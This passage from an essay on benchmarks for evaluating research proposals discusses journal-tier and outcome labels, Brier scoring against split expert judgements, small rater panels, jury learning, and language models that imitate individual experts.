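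Gong and colleagues argue that a journal's decision is a better label than citations because it records the moment of selection. But the label still depends on the judgement of the editors and reviewers who decided what each journal would accept, and of the management experts on the research team who sorted the 19 journals into tiers. The editors and reviewers also saw methods and results, which the pitches leave out, so an expert marked wrong for liking a pitch may have spotted a good idea that its authors tested badly.

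A model can also match the tier without judging quality. If top journals publish more work on certain subjects, a model can learn which subjects go with which journals. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't reveal the answer because untrained models score near chance, but training could have taught the models to use those cues. Their most capable management model averaged 55% on management and 38% on the other seven fields, so much of what it learned was specific to its field. A stricter test would use journals absent from the training data.

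A journal's decisions also partly reflect its standards that year, which shift over time. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on the recent pitches, 12 points below the same model trained on newer papers, and it predicted the top tier about 50% too often.

Untrained models looked much better when they only had to compare two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact tier 39% of the time but picked the pitch from the better journal in 77% of pairs. Like the experts, it seems to have ordered pitches better than it placed them in tiers, which is a good reason to use the pairwise format.

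Another kind of outcome is what researchers go on to study. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' ideas at about 18% of the human level. A proposal that nobody pursued counts as a miss, however good it was. This test is harsher on original work than expert review is, because an expert can like an idea that the rest of the field ignored.

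### Keeping the split

The other approach keeps the disagreement in the data. Suppose 70% of experts prefer proposal X and 30% prefer proposal Y. The consensus label is X, and a model that is certain of X gets the same credit as one that gives X a 70% chance. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, distinguishes the two models. For each expert, it is the squared difference between the probability the model gave X and the expert's choice, counted as 1 for X and 0 for Y. Lower scores are better.

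The certain model scores 0 for each expert who chose X and 1 for each who chose Y, so it averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The calibrated model, whose probability for X matches the share of experts who chose it, averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

| Probability given to X | Matches the majority label | Brier score against the majority label | Brier score against individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
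| 100% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 55% | Yes | 0.20 | 0.23 |

All three predictions have the same accuracy. Against individual experts' judgements, the calibrated prediction has the best Brier score, followed by the near-indifferent one and then the certain one. The certain prediction scores best if the evaluator uses the majority label instead. Models asked for probabilities can therefore still learn to be overconfident if they are trained on a consensus label.

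If s is the share of experts who prefer X and q is the probability that the model gives to X, the average score is

(q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term is the model's error in predicting the experts' split. The second, 0.21 in this example, comes from disagreement among the experts, so no model can avoid it. Scoring against the split also changes the meaning of the human ceiling. A single expert who states an unqualified preference is as overconfident as the certain model, so a model that predicts the split well can score better than any individual expert without being a better judge of proposals.

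Barbara Plank argued for keeping plausible disagreements between annotators in her 2022 paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She calls these differences "human label variation", as distinct from mistakes, and wants researchers to account for them when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* cites earlier work by Davani and colleagues, who found that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators.

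### What four raters can reveal

The main difficulty is that nobody knows s, the true share of experts who prefer X. *TASTE* had four raters per prompt, and Gong and colleagues had about three experts per pitch. If 70% of all experts prefer X, four randomly chosen raters will split three to one in favour of X only 41% of the time. They will be unanimous 25% of the time, evenly split 26% of the time, and three to one in favour of Y 8% of the time. A three-to-one split is therefore compatible with a true share from about 19% to 99%. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 raters per item, and few fields could supply that many experts.

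An evaluator who treats the observed split as the truth will penalise good predictions. With four raters, a model that gave exactly the right probability of 70% would typically appear to be off by 23 percentage points.

Comparing two models is easier because the term s(1 − s) is the same for both and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. One randomly chosen rater per item is enough for a fair comparison if there are enough items. Baig and colleagues asked their models for probabilities, so they could make this comparison using the raters' judgements from before the filters.

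The split among raters also includes mistakes, which adding more raters would not fix. Suppose every expert who reads two proposals carefully prefers X, but 30% of experts misread X and choose Y. The ratings split 70 to 30, just as they would if that 30% had read carefully and preferred Y. A model that gives X a 70% chance predicts these ratings very well, including the misreadings, and scores better than a model that correctly concludes that X is the better proposal. Errors of this kind caused about a third of the classified disagreements in *TASTE*, so they would be common in raw ratings.

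It makes sense to combine this approach with discussion. If raters first correct each other's misreadings and then record their judgements separately, any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect real differences. But discussion also makes their judgements depend on each other, so two raters who have talked provide less independent evidence than two who have not.

### Choosing whose judgements count

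A split also depends on who is on the panel. If 62% of a field puts importance first and 38% puts tractability first, a benchmark builder who recruits mainly from the second group will record a different distribution. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of panel explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The user then specifies a jury, for example by setting how many seats go to a certain group, and the system predicts that jury's verdict.

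Gordon and colleagues developed the method for decisions on which groups may have lasting disagreements, such as whether an online comment is toxic. They asked practitioners to compose juries, and the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the classifications. A forum moderator, for example, might want more jurors from the groups that abusive comments usually target.

A funder could use the same idea for research proposals, for instance by giving eight of twelve seats to researchers who put importance first. A second funder could then change the seats and see which decisions change, which is impossible once a majority vote has merged the judgements. This would not show that the first funder is right to prefer importance. A lack of data is again the obstacle. Online comments can have thousands of annotators, while *TASTE* had ten researchers, too few to learn how any particular group of them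 judges.

### Models of individual experts

A jury of predicted experts requires good predictions of each expert's judgements. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested such predictions on about 300 product ideas that language-model systems had generated from patents. Experts scored the ideas on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The team then asked language models to predict an expert's scores, showing them up to nine earlier scores from either that expert or others.

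The model usually matched an expert's judgements better when it was given that expert's own examples rather than other people's. One comparison measured the overlap between the ideas that the model and the expert each picked as above average, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. On technical validity, the overlap was 0.71 with the expert's own examples and 0.59 with other people's. On market size, it was 0.65 and 0.57.

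Personal examples partly teach a model how generous an expert is. One expert gave a 2 for innovativeness to the idea of using a patented method to customise medical-record software. The model with that expert's examples also gave it a 2, while the model with mixed examples gave it a 4. Both models described the idea in much the same way but differed in how much credit they gave it. An expert's generosity matters less in a pairwise benchmark. The overlap measure also removes differences in harshness, because it compares each idea with the same judge's other scores. The gains on technical validity and market size must therefore have another source.

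Innovativeness was an exception, with examples from other experts giving a better match. It was also one of the qualities on which experts agreed most, and if people broadly share a standard, other people's judgements are useful evidence about it. Competitive advantage doesn't fit this pattern, because experts hardly agreed about it at all, yet personal examples made little difference.

Hirota and colleagues also report that experts agreed more about which ideas were above average than about exact scores, and conclude that the disagreement has a structure. Part of this difference comes from the measures, because Krippendorff's alpha is about zero for raters who answer at random, while two people who each pick a random half of the ideas will overlap by about 0.33. Some of the reported overlaps, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are at or only slightly above that level. The gains from personal examples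 are better evidence that the experts each had consistent standards.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* reports less encouraging results on the same kind of task. The researchers tried several ways of making a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitate each of nine experts. With the best method for each expert, the model matched that expert's exact score between 23% and 46% of the time. Random guessing would match 20% to 25% of the time, because the scales had four or five levels.

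The team also asked the experts to describe their criteria. Adding these descriptions to one of the methods made its predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. The team suggests that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the descriptions, collected after the scoring, were partly rationalisations. A third possibility is that a small model made poor use of the extra text, and a stronger one might do better. Still, the result gives builders reason to be cautious about resolving differences in how raters weigh criteria by asking them to state their weights.

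A model of one expert also copies that expert's errors. If the expert always underrates projects in an unfamiliar area, a perfect imitation will too, and no one can detect the problem from the expert's scores alone.

### Which disagreements each approach handles better

Outcomes are better than a consensus label when raters disagree about what will happen, which was the largest single cause of disagreement in *TASTE*. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, a test on new systems can settle the matter, while a vote only shows which expectation was more popular. Of these options, only outcomes can expose a mistake shared by all the raters, as the 45 pairs from Wen and colleagues show. Outcomes are least useful when the answer is decades away or a wrong decision would do serious damage before anyone could observe the outcome.

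When raters disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, carrying out both projects may not settle the disagreement. If one project produced an important but incomplete finding and the other a small, solid one, the raters would probably still prefer different projects. Keeping their separate judgements is better in such cases, because a consensus label would record the larger group's preference as if it were a fact about the proposals. It is also better for close calls, where a model that rates two proposals about equally should not score lower than one that confidently guesses a winner.

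A recorded split can also serve as a temporary label when people disagree about a future outcome. If 70% of researchers expect a method to work, a benchmark can score models against that forecast now and against the result later. Comparing the two scores would show whether the models had learned to predict research results or only researchers' opinions.

When raters misread a proposal or don't know the earlier work, it is usually better to correct their mistakes and use the resulting consensus. Measuring the outcome would make the mistakes irrelevant, but it would cost thousands of dollars when ten minutes of rereading could have fixed them, and recording the split would preserve them. If the proposal itself is confusing, neither alternative helps until somebody rewrites it. Si and colleagues had to abandon one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent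 the method, and any result would have tested the researcher's idea instead of the original.
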